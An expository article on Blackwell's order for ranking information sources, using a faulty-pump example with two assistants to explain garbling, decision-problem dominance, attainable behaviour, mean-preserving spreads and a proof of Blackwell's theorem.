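# Blackwell's order: ranking sources of answers without knowing who receives them

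## Answers, answer channels and recipients

Blackwell's order ranks sources of information. One source ranks at least as high as another if it is worth at least as much to every decision maker who reasons by the rules of probability, whatever that person already believes and whatever choice they face. David Blackwell studied the ranking in *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), where he credited the basic comparison to Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman. He proved that, when the unknown fact can take only two values, this ranking agrees with a second one, which places a source above any other that can be made from it by adding noise. He left open whether the two agree in general. Sherman and Stein then showed that they do for sources with finitely many possible outcomes, and Blackwell gave a new proof and removed that restriction in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953).

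The ranking matters because advisers often don't know whom they are advising. When a laboratory sells a test or a company releases an AI assistant, strangers use the answers for their own purposes. It is sometimes possible to say that one adviser's answers are more useful than another's without knowing who will use them, for what, and with what beliefs, though less often than one might hope.

### The pump and its two assistants

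The person responsible for a pump does not know whether it is faulty or sound. This unknown fact, which matters to their decision, is the *state*. Two assistants examine the pump, and each answers "faulty" or "sound". Assistant A says "faulty" for 80% of faulty pumps and 20% of sound ones. Assistant B says "faulty" for half of faulty pumps and never for sound ones.

| State of the pump | A says "faulty" | A says "sound" | B says "faulty" | B says "sound" |
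|---|---|---|---|---|
| faulty | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| sound | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 1 |

The two columns for each assistant form its *answer channel*, a table of the probability of each possible answer in each state. Each row of a channel sums to 1 because the assistant always says something. The 0.8 in the first row is the share of faulty pumps that A calls "faulty", not A's confidence or the chance that a pump is faulty once A has said so. Estimating it requires a record of pumps that mechanics later took apart and what A had said about each, which a single conversation with A can't provide.

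Nothing in the table refers to the person asking. It doesn't even contain the proportion of pumps that are faulty.

The literature has several names for such a table. Blackwell called it an experiment and defined it as a set of probability distributions, one for each state. Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, uses "information structure", "experiment" and "signal" interchangeably, while Tamuz (2026), in *The Value and Cost of Information*, prefers "Blackwell experiment". "Signal" is the most confusing of these names because in ordinary speech a signal is a single message, which Liang calls a "signal realization".

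### From an answer to a belief

The *recipient* is whoever hears the answer and then has to act. Before hearing anything the recipient has a *prior*, a probability for each state; here the prior is even odds, 0.5 for faulty and 0.5 for sound. Afterwards they have a *posterior*, the probabilities as revised by the answer. Bayes' rule gives the revision:

$$P(\text{faulty} \mid \text{answer}) = \frac{P(\text{answer} \mid \text{faulty})\,P(\text{faulty})}{P(\text{answer} \mid \text{faulty})\,P(\text{faulty}) + P(\text{answer} \mid \text{sound})\,P(\text{sound})}$$

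The denominator is the overall probability of hearing that answer. When A says "faulty", the numerator is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 and the denominator is 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5, so the posterior is 0.8. When B says "faulty", the numerator and denominator are both 0.25, because B never says it about a sound pump, so the posterior is 1. When B says "sound", the posterior probability that the pump is faulty is 0.25 / 0.75 = 1/3.

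| Answer | How often the recipient hears it | Posterior probability of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| A: "faulty" | 1/2 | 0.8 |
| A: "sound" | 1/2 | 0.2 |
| B: "faulty" | 1/4 | 1 |
| B: "sound" | 3/4 | 1/3 |

For each assistant, the posteriors, weighted by how often they occur, average to the prior of 0.5. (For B, 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/2.) The average equals the prior for every channel and every prior. Liang's intuition is that anyone who expected, on average, to become more convinced of a fault should already be more convinced. A channel therefore can't shift a Bayesian recipient's beliefs in one direction on average; it can only spread them around the prior. A and B spread them differently. B moves the recipient from 1/2 to certainty a quarter of the time, and only to 1/3 the rest of the time.

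A second way of writing Bayes' rule separates what comes from the recipient from what comes from the adviser:

$$\frac{P(\text{faulty} \mid \text{answer})}{P(\text{sound} \mid \text{answer})} = \frac{P(\text{answer} \mid \text{faulty})}{P(\text{answer} \mid \text{sound})} \times \frac{P(\text{faulty})}{P(\text{sound})}$$

The first factor on the right is the *likelihood ratio*, which compares two entries in the same column of the channel. For A's "faulty" it is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. The second factor is the recipient's prior odds. A recipient who starts at even odds ends at 4 to 1, which is the 0.8 in the table. A recipient who looks after a fleet of new pumps, of which one in a hundred is faulty, starts at 1 to 99 and ends at 4 to 99, so the same answer from A leaves them a little under 4% sure of a fault. In Liang's medical example, 1% of people have a condition, and a person who tests positive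 on a test with a likelihood ratio of 19 is still more likely healthy than not.

The likelihood ratio also shows why a single answer, taken alone, has no definite content. Suppose a third assistant calls 80% of faulty pumps "faulty", as A does, but also calls 80% of sound pumps "faulty". The likelihood ratio is 1, so the recipient learns nothing from that answer. No number of transcripts about faulty pumps would distinguish this assistant from A, because the two differ only on sound pumps. What a recipient can learn from an answer depends on how probable that answer would have been in the other states, and only the full channel specifies those probabilities.

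Blackwell's order ranks channels, not individual answers. Frankel and Kamenica (2019) make the same distinction in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, between a piece of news and the "news-generating process" that produced it. They study the piece of news, with good reason, since an editor choosing a headline already has the story. But an adviser who will answer many questions for many people corresponds to the process, and anyone choosing between two advisers has to choose before hearing their answers.

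### What a channel is worth to one recipient

Beliefs have a use when there is something to decide. A *decision problem* consists of a prior, a set of available actions, and a payoff for each action in each state. (Liang keeps the prior separate and gives the name to the actions and payoffs alone; Tamuz includes it, as here.)

A pump owner can either replace the pump now or leave it running. Replacement costs 5,000 euros, while a faulty pump left in place breaks down and causes 10,000 euros of damage. Compared with leaving it, replacing a faulty pump therefore gains 5,000 euros and replacing a sound one loses 5,000. The owner should replace the pump if the probability of a fault is at least 0.5. If replacement cost 2,000 euros, the gain would be 8,000 and the loss 2,000, so the owner should replace the pump if the probability is at least 0.2.

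That cut-off is the *decision threshold* t, the lowest probability of a fault at which the recipient replaces the pump. Frankel and Kamenica show that a choice between two actions, each right in one of two states, can always be reduced to such a threshold. After rescaling, replacing the pump has a payoff of 1 − t if it is faulty and −t if it is sound, and leaving it has a payoff of 0 either way. For the pump owner, one unit of payoff is 10,000 euros, the cost of a breakdown. A recipient who thinks a fault has probability p has an expected payoff of p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t = p − t from replacing, so they replace the pump when p is at least t and otherwise leave it, with a payoff of 0.

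The *value* of a channel is the recipient's expected payoff with the channel minus their expected payoff without it, when they act as well as they can in both cases. For the owner with t = 0.5:

- Without any answer, p = 0.5, and replacing and leaving both have an expected payoff of 0.
- With A, half the time p = 0.8 and the owner replaces, expecting 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. The other half of the time p = 0.2 and they leave the pump alone. The value is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, or 1,500 euros.
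- With B, a quarter of the time p = 1 and the owner replaces, for a payoff of 0.5. Otherwise p = 1/3 and they leave it. The value is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125, or 1,250 euros.

This owner should prefer A. Counting correct answers gives the same ranking, since on an even mix of pumps A is right 80% of the time and B 75%. The two methods agree because, when both mistakes are equally bad and the prior is even, maximising payoff is the same as maximising the number of correct calls. Ranking advisers by accuracy therefore assumes a recipient with that prior and those payoffs, so it is not neutral between recipients.

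Some authors define "value" slightly differently. Tamuz uses it for the whole expected payoff with the channel, without subtracting the payoff the recipient could expect without it. The subtracted amount is the same for A and B, so both definitions always rank the two channels the same way.

The calculation also assumes that the owner knows the table, updates by Bayes' rule and cares about expected payoff. Eichberger and Pasichnichenko (2025), in *Value of Partial Information*, point out that Blackwell's analysis covers only expected-utility maximisers who know the information structure. A recipient who doesn't know how often B misses faults can't calculate the 1/3 from B's "sound".

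### Valuing answers one at a time

A single answer can be given a value if the decision problem is fixed. In Frankel and Kamenica's formula, an answer that moves the recipient from a prior q to a posterior p is worth the distance between p and t if t, the threshold at which the recipient's choice changes, lies strictly between q and p. If q and p lie on the same side of t, the answer is worth nothing, because the recipient does what they would have done anyway. In their example, where the threshold is 0.5, going from 0.49 to 0.9 is worth 0.4, but going from 0.51 to 0.9, nearly the same change in belief, is worth zero. An answer can therefore change someone's belief a lot and still have no value, which is one reason to distinguish influence from value.

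A channel's value is the average of these single-answer values, weighted by how often it gives each answer. But the ranking of single answers can differ from the ranking of channels. Consider a recipient with t = 0.55, who leaves the pump alone unless an assistant gives them reason to act. To this recipient, B's "faulty" is worth 0.45 and A's only 0.25, while "sound" is worth nothing from either. Someone comparing the assistants only when both said "faulty" would therefore pick B. But B says "faulty" on a quarter of all occasions and A on half, so B's channel is worth about 0.11 and A's 0.125.

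At t = 0.5, the value of a single answer is not well defined, because the prior sits on the threshold and the owner is indifferent before hearing anything. If they would have replaced the pump, all the benefit of A comes from the answer "sound", which is worth 0.3 because it saves them a needless replacement, while "faulty" is worth nothing. If they would have left it, "faulty" is worth 0.3 and "sound" is worth nothing. Frankel and Kamenica assume that the recipient picks each action half the time, which makes either answer worth 0.15. The channel as a whole is worth 0.15 under all three conventions.

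### The same channels for other recipients

Neither assistant has any value to an owner with t = 0.1, perhaps a hospital, where a breakdown costs ten times as much as a new pump. Every posterior in the table above exceeds 0.1, including the 0.2 after A's "sound", so the hospital replaces the pump whatever it hears. At t = 0.3, A is worth 0.5 × (0.3 − 0.2) = 0.05, because its "sound" brings the probability below the threshold. B is still worth nothing, because its "sound" leaves the probability at 1/3, still above the threshold. A recipient who acts only when close to certain ranks B above A.

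More information can also fail to help. Suppose the owner with t = 0.5 asks A twice, and A's two examinations go wrong independently of each other. If A says "faulty" both times, which has probability 0.34, the posterior is about 0.94. If the answers conflict, it is 0.5, and if A says "sound" both times, it is about 0.06. The pair of answers is a richer source than one answer, but its value to this owner is 0.34 × (0.94 − 0.5), or about 0.15, the same as the value of one answer. The second answer adds nothing because the owner never has a strict reason to depart from the first. (Liang sets this as an exercise, with an adviser who is right three times in four.) For an owner with t = 0.7, however, the second answer raises the value from 0.05 to about 0.08.

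Two channels may therefore be equally valuable to one recipient but not to another, and we can infer little about other thresholds from a value computed for one. A ranking for unknown recipients would have to hold at every threshold, for every prior, and for people with more than two options. Liang calls this a strong condition and warns that channels generally can't be ranked this way.

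## What "more informative" means

Some pump owners do better with A and others with B, but a third channel can be worse than A for all of them. Suppose A's answers reach the owner over a bad telephone line that swaps "faulty" and "sound" a quarter of the time, whatever the condition of the pump. What the owner hears is a new channel, Channel C. If the pump is faulty, the owner hears "faulty" either because A said it and the line left it alone (0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6) or because A said "sound" and the line swapped it (0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05), for a total probability of 0.65. If the pump is sound, the probability of hearing "faulty" is 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.35.

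Any sensible definition should make A more informative than C. The literature has four main definitions, based on noise, payoffs, what recipients can do, and what they come to believe. The four always agree by Blackwell's theorem, though this is far from obvious from the definitions.

### Garbling

C is a *garbling* of A if it is possible to obtain C from A by replacing each answer at random, with probabilities that don't depend on the state. In matrix form, with a row for each state, C is a garbling of A if there is a matrix M, with no negative entries and with rows that sum to 1, such that AM = C. M has a row for each of A's answers and a column for each of C's, and each entry is the probability that the first turns into the second. For the telephone line:

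$$\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.2 \\ 0.2 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}}_{A}\;\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix} 0.75 & 0.25 \\ 0.25 & 0.75 \end{pmatrix}}_{M} = \underbrace{\begin{pmatrix} 0.65 & 0.35 \\ 0.35 & 0.65 \end{pmatrix}}_{C}$$

M has no row or column for the state, and the definition depends on this because alterations that depend on the state can carry information about it. Suppose that, instead of a bad line, someone who knows the pump's condition intercepts A's answers and changes "faulty" to "sound" whenever the pump is sound. The owner now hears "faulty" for 80% of faulty pumps and for no sound ones, so this is a better channel than A. A is a garbling of it that keeps "faulty" with probability 0.95 and changes "sound" to "faulty" with probability 0.2.

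Garbling can't be undone, except in trivial cases such as swapping the labels. To get A back from C, someone would have to report "faulty" with probability x when C's answer is "faulty" and with probability y when it is "sound", where 0.65x + 0.35y = 0.8 and 0.35x + 0.65y = 0.2. The only solution is x = 1.5 and y = −0.5, which can't be probabilities.

Besides random flips, garblings include merging two answers into one and forgetting an answer. In Liang's main example, the recipient asks the same source twice and forgets the second reply. QuantEcon's lecture *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* has an example that carries over to pumps. An assistant says "faulty", "unsure" or "sound" with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 if the pump is faulty, and 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 if it is sound. If it has to give a verdict and tosses a coin whenever it is unsure, it is right 75% of the time in either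 state. Although "unsure" is equally likely in both states, replacing it with a coin toss makes the answers less useful to some owners. An owner with a threshold of t = 0.5 loses nothing, since either version is worth 0.125 to them. An owner with t = 0.8 gets 0.02 from the three-answer version, because "faulty" raises their probability of a fault to 6/7. They get nothing from the two-answer version, because the coin tosses mix guesses with the confident verdicts, so "faulty" raises that probability only to 3/4.

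The most informative channel always reveals the state, and every other channel is a garbling of it. An assistant who says the same thing about every pump is the least informative channel, a garbling of all the others.

### Worth at least as much in every decision problem

The second definition is about payoffs. A *Blackwell-dominates* C if the value of A is at least the value of C in every decision problem, and so with every prior. With even odds, some of the values are:

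| Threshold t | Value of A | Value of C |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.025 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.075 |
| 0.7 | 0.05 | 0 |

The definition also covers recipients whose decision isn't whether to replace a pump. An insurer might have to state a probability of a fault, and lose the square of the difference between that number and the truth (1 for faulty, 0 for sound). The insurer minimizes their expected loss by stating their posterior. That expected loss is 0.25 without an answer, 0.16 with A, and 0.2275 with C, so A is worth 0.09 to them and C is worth 0.0225.

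No list of such cases can establish dominance, because there are infinitely many decision problems. The garbling matrix does establish it, because anyone who has A can reproduce the other source by randomly flipping A's answers with the probabilities in the matrix.

The words "every prior" add less than they seem to. In an expected payoff, the probability of a state only ever appears multiplied by the payoffs in that state, so changing the prior has the same effect on choices as rescaling the payoffs. Take the manager of a fleet of new pumps, of which one in a hundred is faulty, and suppose that this manager replaces a pump when the probability of a fault is at least 0.02. Weighting the payoffs by the prior gives a gain of 0.01 × 0.98 from replacing a faulty pump and a loss of 0.99 × 0.02 from replacing a sound one. An owner with even odds and a threshold of about 0.67 weighs the two in the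 same proportion, so the two people respond to any channel in the same way. If A is worth at least as much as C in every problem with one prior that rules out no state, it is therefore worth at least as much with every prior. (Liang leaves the proof to the reader, and QuantEcon notes the same simplification.)

### Attainable behaviour

The third definition uses patterns of behaviour, without payoffs or priors. A pattern of behaviour specifies, for each state, how likely the recipient is to take each action. For a pump owner, it consists of the shares of faulty and sound pumps they replace. An owner who follows A replaces 80% of faulty pumps and 20% of sound ones. An owner who ignores A and replaces every pump has shares of 100% and 100%.

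More generally, an owner can replace the pump with probability x after "faulty" and with probability y after "sound". With A, this gives the pair

$$(0.8x + 0.2y,\;\; 0.2x + 0.8y).$$

As x and y run from 0 to 1, the pairs fill a parallelogram with corners (0, 0), (0.8, 0.2), (1, 1) and (0.2, 0.8). This is A's set of *attainable behaviour*. C's parallelogram has corners (0, 0), (0.65, 0.35), (1, 1) and (0.35, 0.65), and lies inside A's. On the third definition, A is at least as informative as C if, for every set of actions, every behaviour attainable with C is attainable with A. Someone who has A and wants to replace 65% of faulty pumps and 35% of sound ones can do so by setting x = 0.75 and y = 0.25. These numbers are the first column of M because, as Liang remarks, a rule for turning answers into actions is itself a garbling, with actions in place of the new answers.

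With a channel that reveals the state, every pair in the unit square is attainable. If the assistant always says the same thing, the owner must treat faulty and sound pumps alike, so the set of attainable pairs shrinks to the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The size of the set shows how closely a recipient can fit their actions to the state. A channel's influence can also mean the behaviour it makes attainable.

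The definition allows the recipient to toss coins. Without them, a recipient who had A could choose only the four corners, and (0.65, 0.35) is not one of them, so A would not count as more informative than C. More generally, Börgers (2023) explains in *Notes on Blackwell Dominance* that if the decision maker could not randomise, pure noise could look useful because it would let them do things they couldn't do before. Coins matter only for comparing the sets, and a Bayesian who wants the highest expected payoff never needs one.

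In principle, the comparison must also hold for sets of more than two actions. In 1953 Blackwell defined weaker comparisons that each consider only problems with a given number of actions, and found that they all give the same ranking when there are two states, as with the pump. The two parallelograms are therefore enough to compare A and C.

### The definition of 1951

Blackwell's first paper on the subject gives a definition close to this third one, stated in terms of losses. Blackwell described an action by a list of losses, one for each state. A rule for choosing an action after seeing an experiment's outcome then produces a *loss vector*, which lists the expected loss in each state. For a given set of actions, a loss vector is attainable if some rule, possibly a randomised one, produces it. One experiment is more informative than another if, for every set of actions, its set of attainable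 loss vectors contains the other's.

A new pump costs the owner 5,000 euros and a breakdown costs 10,000. In units of 10,000 euros, the losses for a faulty and a sound pump are (0.5, 0.5) if the owner replaces it and (1, 0) if the owner leaves it. Following A gives an expected loss of 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6 if the pump is faulty and 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 if it is sound. Following C gives (0.675, 0.175). The owner could get the same expected losses from A by tossing the coins described above, but has no reason to, since (0.6, 0.1) is better in both states.

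A set of attainable vectors contains many that nobody would choose. Börgers calls the approach "somewhat agnostic" because it examines what is feasible and not which feasible option is best. Blackwell showed that nothing changes if one looks only at the good vectors. His containment condition is equivalent to each of the following, required for every set of actions:

- for each loss vector attainable with the second experiment, the first has one that is no worse in any state;
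- for any weights on the states, the lowest weighted loss is no higher with the first experiment than with the second;
- the lowest sum of losses over the states is no higher with the first;
- the lowest attainable worst-case loss, meaning the largest of the expected losses in the different states, is no higher with the first.

If we read the weights in the second condition as a prior, it becomes the payoff definition with losses in place of payoffs. The last condition involves no prior, so an owner who won't put a probability on a fault and wants only to minimize the loss in the worst state never does worse with a Blackwell-dominant channel.

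Blackwell credited this definition, along with the phrase "more informative", to Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman, citing only a private communication. QuantEcon dates their work to 1949, and *H. F. Bohnenblust*, a list of his writings for the research organisation RAND, includes *Reconnaissance in Game Theory* from that year, which is probably where they set it out. Blackwell also credited them with proving that the comparison amounts to comparing averages of convex functions. In his 1953 paper, he calls their comparison the "original method" and describes the comparison by garbling as his own, which seems a fair division of the credit.

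The lack of a prior in the early definition may not be a coincidence. Blackwell's paper comes from a Berkeley symposium of summer 1950. In *A Conversation with David Blackwell*, a 1984 interview with the statistician Morris DeGroot, Blackwell recalled that an economist at RAND had wanted help estimating the probability of a major war within five years. Blackwell had replied that the question made no sense, because probability applied to long sequences of repeatable events. A couple of weeks later, in "about 1950, maybe 1951", Leonard Jimmie Savage talked him out of this view. Blackwell didn't connect the story with the comparison of experiments, and he said he had already been thinking about statistical problems in terms of priors for some years, while regretting that this "didn't correspond with reality". Still, a statistician on either side of his argument with Savage could have accepted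 a definition that ranks experiments by sets of losses.

### More widely spread posteriors

The fourth definition compares the beliefs that the sources produce. Starting from even odds, A leaves the recipient with a belief of 0.8 or 0.2 with equal probability, and C leaves them with 0.65 or 0.35 with equal probability. A's posteriors are a *mean-preserving spread* of C's if we can get A's distribution from C's by scattering each value while keeping its average.

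Someone who has heard "faulty" over the bad line believes in a fault with probability 0.65. If they now learned what A had actually said, their belief would move to 0.8 with probability 0.75 and to 0.2 with probability 0.25. The average is their starting belief, 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65. Someone at 0.35 would likewise move to 0.2 with probability 0.75 and to 0.8 with probability 0.25. Together the two cases give 0.8 half the time and 0.2 half the time, which is A's distribution. By this definition, A is at least as informative as C if its posteriors are a mean-preserving spread of C's.

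Garbling goes from A to C by adding noise to answers, while the spread goes in the opposite direction, from C to A, by adding variation to beliefs. The two also use different probabilities. In M, 0.75 is the probability that the owner hears "faulty" given that A's answer was "faulty". In the spread, 0.75 is the probability that A's answer was "faulty" given that the owner heard "faulty". Börgers derives the second probability from the first by Bayes' rule. They are equal here only because "faulty" and "sound" are equally common in both channels.

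"More spread out" also doesn't mean "higher variance". With even odds, the variance of the posteriors is 0.09 for A and about 0.083 for B, but an owner with t = 0.9 gains 0.025 from B and nothing from A. Liang points out that a measure like variance, which puts all channels in a single line, can't match an order that leaves some pairs unranked. The variance of the posteriors equals what the insurer who states a probability gains from a channel, so ranking by variance works for that insurer but not necessarily for anyone else.

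### What happens on a particular pump

Garbling is a relation between two tables, so it can hold even when no noisy telephone line connects the assistants. Suppose a third assistant, made by another company and using different instruments, happens to be right 65% of the time in each state. Its table is the same as C's, so A Blackwell-dominates it, even though it has no connection to A.

The two tables don't determine how the answers go together on any given pump. Here are three possibilities, all with the same A and the same C:

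| How the errors are related | Both right | Only A right | Only C right | Both wrong | Probability of a fault if both say "faulty" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C is A heard over the bad line | 60% | 20% | 5% | 15% | 0.80 |
| Errors are independent in each state | 52% | 28% | 13% | 7% | 0.88 |
| A and C are never wrong together | 45% | 35% | 20% | 0% | 1 |

In every row, C is right and A is wrong about some pumps. Dominance concerns averages over many answers, so a recipient of C is not necessarily worse informed every time.

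The rows differ in what C adds for someone who already has A. If C is A over the bad line, it adds nothing, because the line's swaps are unrelated to the pump. If the errors are independent, agreement between A and C raises the posterior from 0.80 to 0.88. In that case, an owner with even odds and t = 0.75 gets 0.025 from A alone and about 0.039 from both. If A and C are never wrong together, they are right whenever they agree. A's dominance over C is therefore a reason to discard C only if the recipient can have just one of them.

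Börgers distinguishes three relations. A *implies* C if anyone who knows A's answer also knows C's. A *makes C redundant* if, for any decision, having both answers is no better than having A's alone. A is *more informative than* C if, for any decision, having A's answer is at least as good as having C's, and the separate tables are enough to determine this. When C is A's answer sent over the bad line, A makes C redundant without implying it, because nobody can tell from A's answer whether the line will swap it. When the errors are independent, A is more informative than C but doesn't make it redundant.

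Recipients usually have other sources too, and the choice between A and C can then depend on how the sources' errors are related. Blackwell proved that if A dominates C, then A combined with a third source dominates C combined with that source, provided the third source is independent of both in each state. The proof does not apply if the third source's errors are related to those of A or C. Liang describes a stronger order, from work by Brooks, Frankel and Kamenica, which requires A combined with any further source to dominate C combined with the same source. A fails this test if its errors are independent of C's, because the further source could be A itself. Hearing A twice is no better than hearing it once, so it is worse than hearing A and C together.

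### How much better

One channel can dominate another without being more accurate. An assistant that says "sound" whenever A would say "faulty", and "faulty" whenever A would say "sound", is wrong 80% of the time. But each of the two channels is a garbling of the other, so a recipient who knows the table does equally well with either. Blackwell's order ranks channels by what a recipient can extract from the answers, whether or not the answers are true as they stand.

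The order also doesn't measure how much more informative one source is than another. If the telephone line swapped one answer in a thousand, the resulting channel would be right 79.94% of the time, and A would dominate it. A also dominates an assistant that answers "sound" for every pump, and the order doesn't distinguish this large advantage from the negligible one. The size of A's advantage over C depends on who uses the answers. It is 750 euros per pump for the owner with t = 0.5 and zero for the hospital with t = 0.1.

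## Why the definitions agree: Blackwell's theorem proved

Let K and L be two answer channels for the same states, with finitely many states and finitely many answers. Blackwell's theorem says that the following statements are either all true or all false:

- L is a garbling of K: there is a table M of probabilities with KM = L.
- For every finite set of actions, every behaviour attainable with L is attainable with K.
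- K is worth at least as much as L in every decision problem.
- For every prior, the posteriors from K are a mean-preserving spread of the posteriors from L.
- For every prior and every continuous convex function of the posterior, the function's average is at least as large with K as with L. (A function is convex if its graph never rises above the straight line joining two of its points.)

*The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls the garbling statement structural, the behaviour statement strategic and the payoff statement decision-theoretic, and attributes the theorem's depth to their equivalence. The garbling statement involves only two tables of numbers, while the payoff statement involves every possible recipient. Most of the proof is short, but getting from payoffs back to garbling is hard because we have to obtain a specific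 table M from only the fact that nobody prefers L.

### Adding the noise privately

Suppose that L is a garbling of K, and that a recipient of L follows some rule D, a table with the probability of each action after each answer. The product LD gives the probability of each action in each state. Since L = KM,

$$LD = (KM)D = K(MD).$$

MD is also a rule, which gives the probability of each action after each of K's answers. In every state, a recipient of K who follows it takes each action with the same probability as the recipient of L does, so their expected payoffs are equal whatever their prior and payoffs.

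For the pump, M is the bad telephone line. An owner who has A's answer can imitate the line by tossing two coins and swapping the answer if both land heads. This doesn't require knowing the pump's condition, so the owner's best payoff with A can't be lower than with C.

The algebra also lets us derive garbling from behaviour. Liang takes the possible actions to be L's own answers, so that acting means announcing one of them. A recipient of L can repeat the answer they hear, which makes their behaviour the table L itself. If a recipient of K can achieve the same behaviour, some rule M satisfies KM = L, and M is the garbling.

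### The same argument through beliefs

Suppose the owner hears B instead of A over the bad line. They hear "faulty" 37.5% of the time. In half of those cases B said "faulty", and in the other half B said "sound" and the line swapped it. A fault is certain if B said "faulty" and has probability 1/3 if B said "sound". The swap carries no further information about the pump, so the owner can average the two posteriors: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1/3 = 2/3. After the owner hears "sound", the chance that B said "faulty" is 0.1, so the posterior is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.4.

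The same holds for any garbling. The posterior after an answer k from L is an average of K's posteriors:

$$\text{posterior after } k = \sum_j P(K \text{ answered } j \mid L \text{ answers } k) \times \text{posterior after } j.$$

Each of L's posteriors is an average of K's posteriors. Spreading each average back over the values that went into it gives K's posteriors, so K's posteriors are a mean-preserving spread of L's.

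With two states, the expected payoff from each action is a straight line in the recipient's belief p. The recipient picks the action with the highest line at p, so their best expected payoff, v(p), is the maximum of these lines and therefore convex. For a pump owner, v(p) is the larger of p − t and 0, which is flat up to t and then rises. By *Jensen's inequality*, scattering a value while keeping its mean never lowers the average of a convex function. The average of v over the posteriors is the recipient's expected payoff, so a recipient of K can expect at least as much as a recipient of L.

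For an owner with t = 0.7, the posteriors of 2/3 and 0.4 are both too low to justify a new pump, so B over the bad line is worth nothing. Without the line, B sometimes raises the probability to 1 and is worth 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075. The gain depends on the posteriors scattering to both sides of the bend in v at t. The hospital with t = 0.1 gains nothing from a clean line because all its posteriors lie on the rising part of v's graph, where the payoff at the average belief equals the average payoff.

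The payoff statement implies the statement about convex functions, even though not every convex function comes from someone's decision. Blackwell noted that maxima of finitely many straight lines approximate every continuous convex function, and each such maximum is the best payoff of some recipient with finitely many actions. Tamuz states as an exercise that, for two states, a function is some recipient's v if and only if it is convex, continuous, and differentiable at 0 and 1.

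### When no noise will do

Suppose now that L is not a garbling of K. The proof has to find a recipient to whom L is worth strictly more.

Each garbling of K that has the same possible answers as L can be treated as a point whose coordinates are the entries of its table. For garblings of A with two answers, two coordinates are enough because each row sums to 1. Let x be the share of faulty pumps that the channel labels "faulty", and y the share of sound pumps that it labels "faulty". These garblings fill the same parallelogram as A's attainable behaviour. C lies inside it, and B, at (0.5, 0), lies outside.

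The set of garblings is convex, meaning that it contains the straight segment between any two of its points. If M₁ and M₂ are two ways of adding noise, tossing a coin to choose between them is a third way, and each point on the segment corresponds to a coin with some bias. The set is also bounded and closed (it includes its edges). By the *separating hyperplane theorem*, for any point outside a closed convex set, there is a flat surface (in the plane, a straight line) with the set on one side and the point strictly on the other.

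The equation of such a surface has one coefficient for each entry of the table. If v(i, k) is the coefficient for state i and answer k, then every garbling G of K satisfies

$$\sum_{i,k} v(i,k)\,G(i,k) \;<\; \sum_{i,k} v(i,k)\,L(i,k).$$

We can read the coefficients as payoffs for a recipient who considers all n states equally likely, has one action for each of L's answers, and receives v(i, k) for taking action k in state i. Whatever rule this recipient follows with K, their behaviour is one of the garblings G, and their expected payoff is the left-hand side divided by n. With L they can take the action that the answer names, which yields the right-hand side divided by n, so L is worth strictly more to them. So if K is worth at least as much as L to everyone, L must be a garbling of K, which completes the proof.

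The argument works because expected payoffs are linear in the probabilities and the theorem covers every possible payoff table. Some recipient's payoffs therefore match the separating surface, whatever its direction.

### A recipient for whom B wins

The function x − 4y is 0 on the lower edge of A's parallelogram, which runs from (0, 0) to (0.8, 0.2), and negative everywhere else in the parallelogram. At B it is 0.5, so the coefficients 1 and −4 separate B from the garblings of A.

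As payoffs, they describe a recipient who gains 1 by replacing a faulty pump, loses 4 by replacing a sound one, and gets 0 for leaving a pump alone. Dividing by 5 to return to the usual scale gives 0.2 and −0.8, the payoffs of an owner with t = 0.8. For such an owner, a breakdown might cost 10,000 euros and a replacement 8,000.

With B, this owner replaces a pump only after hearing "faulty". That answer comes a quarter of the time and is always right, and each replacement saves 2,000 euros, so B is worth 500 euros per pump. With A, the owner's probability of a fault after "faulty" is exactly 0.8. Replacing the pump then saves 2,000 euros with probability 0.8 and wastes 8,000 with probability 0.2, so the average gain is zero. No other way of using A's answers can do better, since the inequality covers every rule, including those that involve coin tosses.

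Other lines also fit in the gap between B and the parallelogram, and each corresponds to a different recipient. The line with coefficients 0.3 and −0.7 corresponds to the owner with t = 0.7. The sum of a point's coordinates weighted by these coefficients is at most 0.10 in the parallelogram, but 0.15 at B. The owner's expected payoff is half this sum, so it is 0.05 with A and 0.075 with B.

In the other direction, no random replacement of B's answers can produce A. A is worth 1,500 euros to the owner with t = 0.5 and B is worth 1,250, but a garbling of B can't be worth more than B to any owner.

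### What a witness establishes

We call a recipient who strictly prefers L a *witness* against K's dominance. For any K and L, exactly one of the two exists: a garbling table or a witness. Either one settles whether K dominates L, and checking it takes only arithmetic, even if it was hard to find.

The proof also shows that a witness never needs more actions than L has answers, and that its states can be taken as equally likely. If L only answers "yes" or "no", two actions are enough, even when there are hundreds of states.

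The witness may be an unusual sort of person, and their preference may be slight. Suppose an assistant says "faulty" for one in 200 faulty pumps and "sound" for every other pump. The owner with t = 0.8 prefers it to A by 5 euros per pump, so A does not dominate it. To the owner with t = 0.5, it is worth 12.50 euros per pump and A is worth 1,500. A witness refutes the claim that K is at least as good for everyone, but a company that sells only to owners with thresholds near 0.5 could reasonably ignore this one.

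Two channels can also be mirror images of each other and still have witnesses in both directions. Lämmel and Shikhman (2019) discuss such a pair, from Rauh and colleagues, in *Shannon's comparison of channels characterized by optimal decision making*. In terms of pumps, one assistant says "faulty" for 90% of faulty pumps and never for sound ones, and the other says "sound" for 90% of sound pumps and never for faulty ones. If half the pumps are faulty, both assistants are right 95% of the time. A recipient who gets 2 for the right action on a faulty pump and 1 for the right action on a sound one expects 1.40 with the first assistant and 1.45 with the second. If the two payoffs are swapped, the recipient expects 1.45 with the first and 1.40 with the second.

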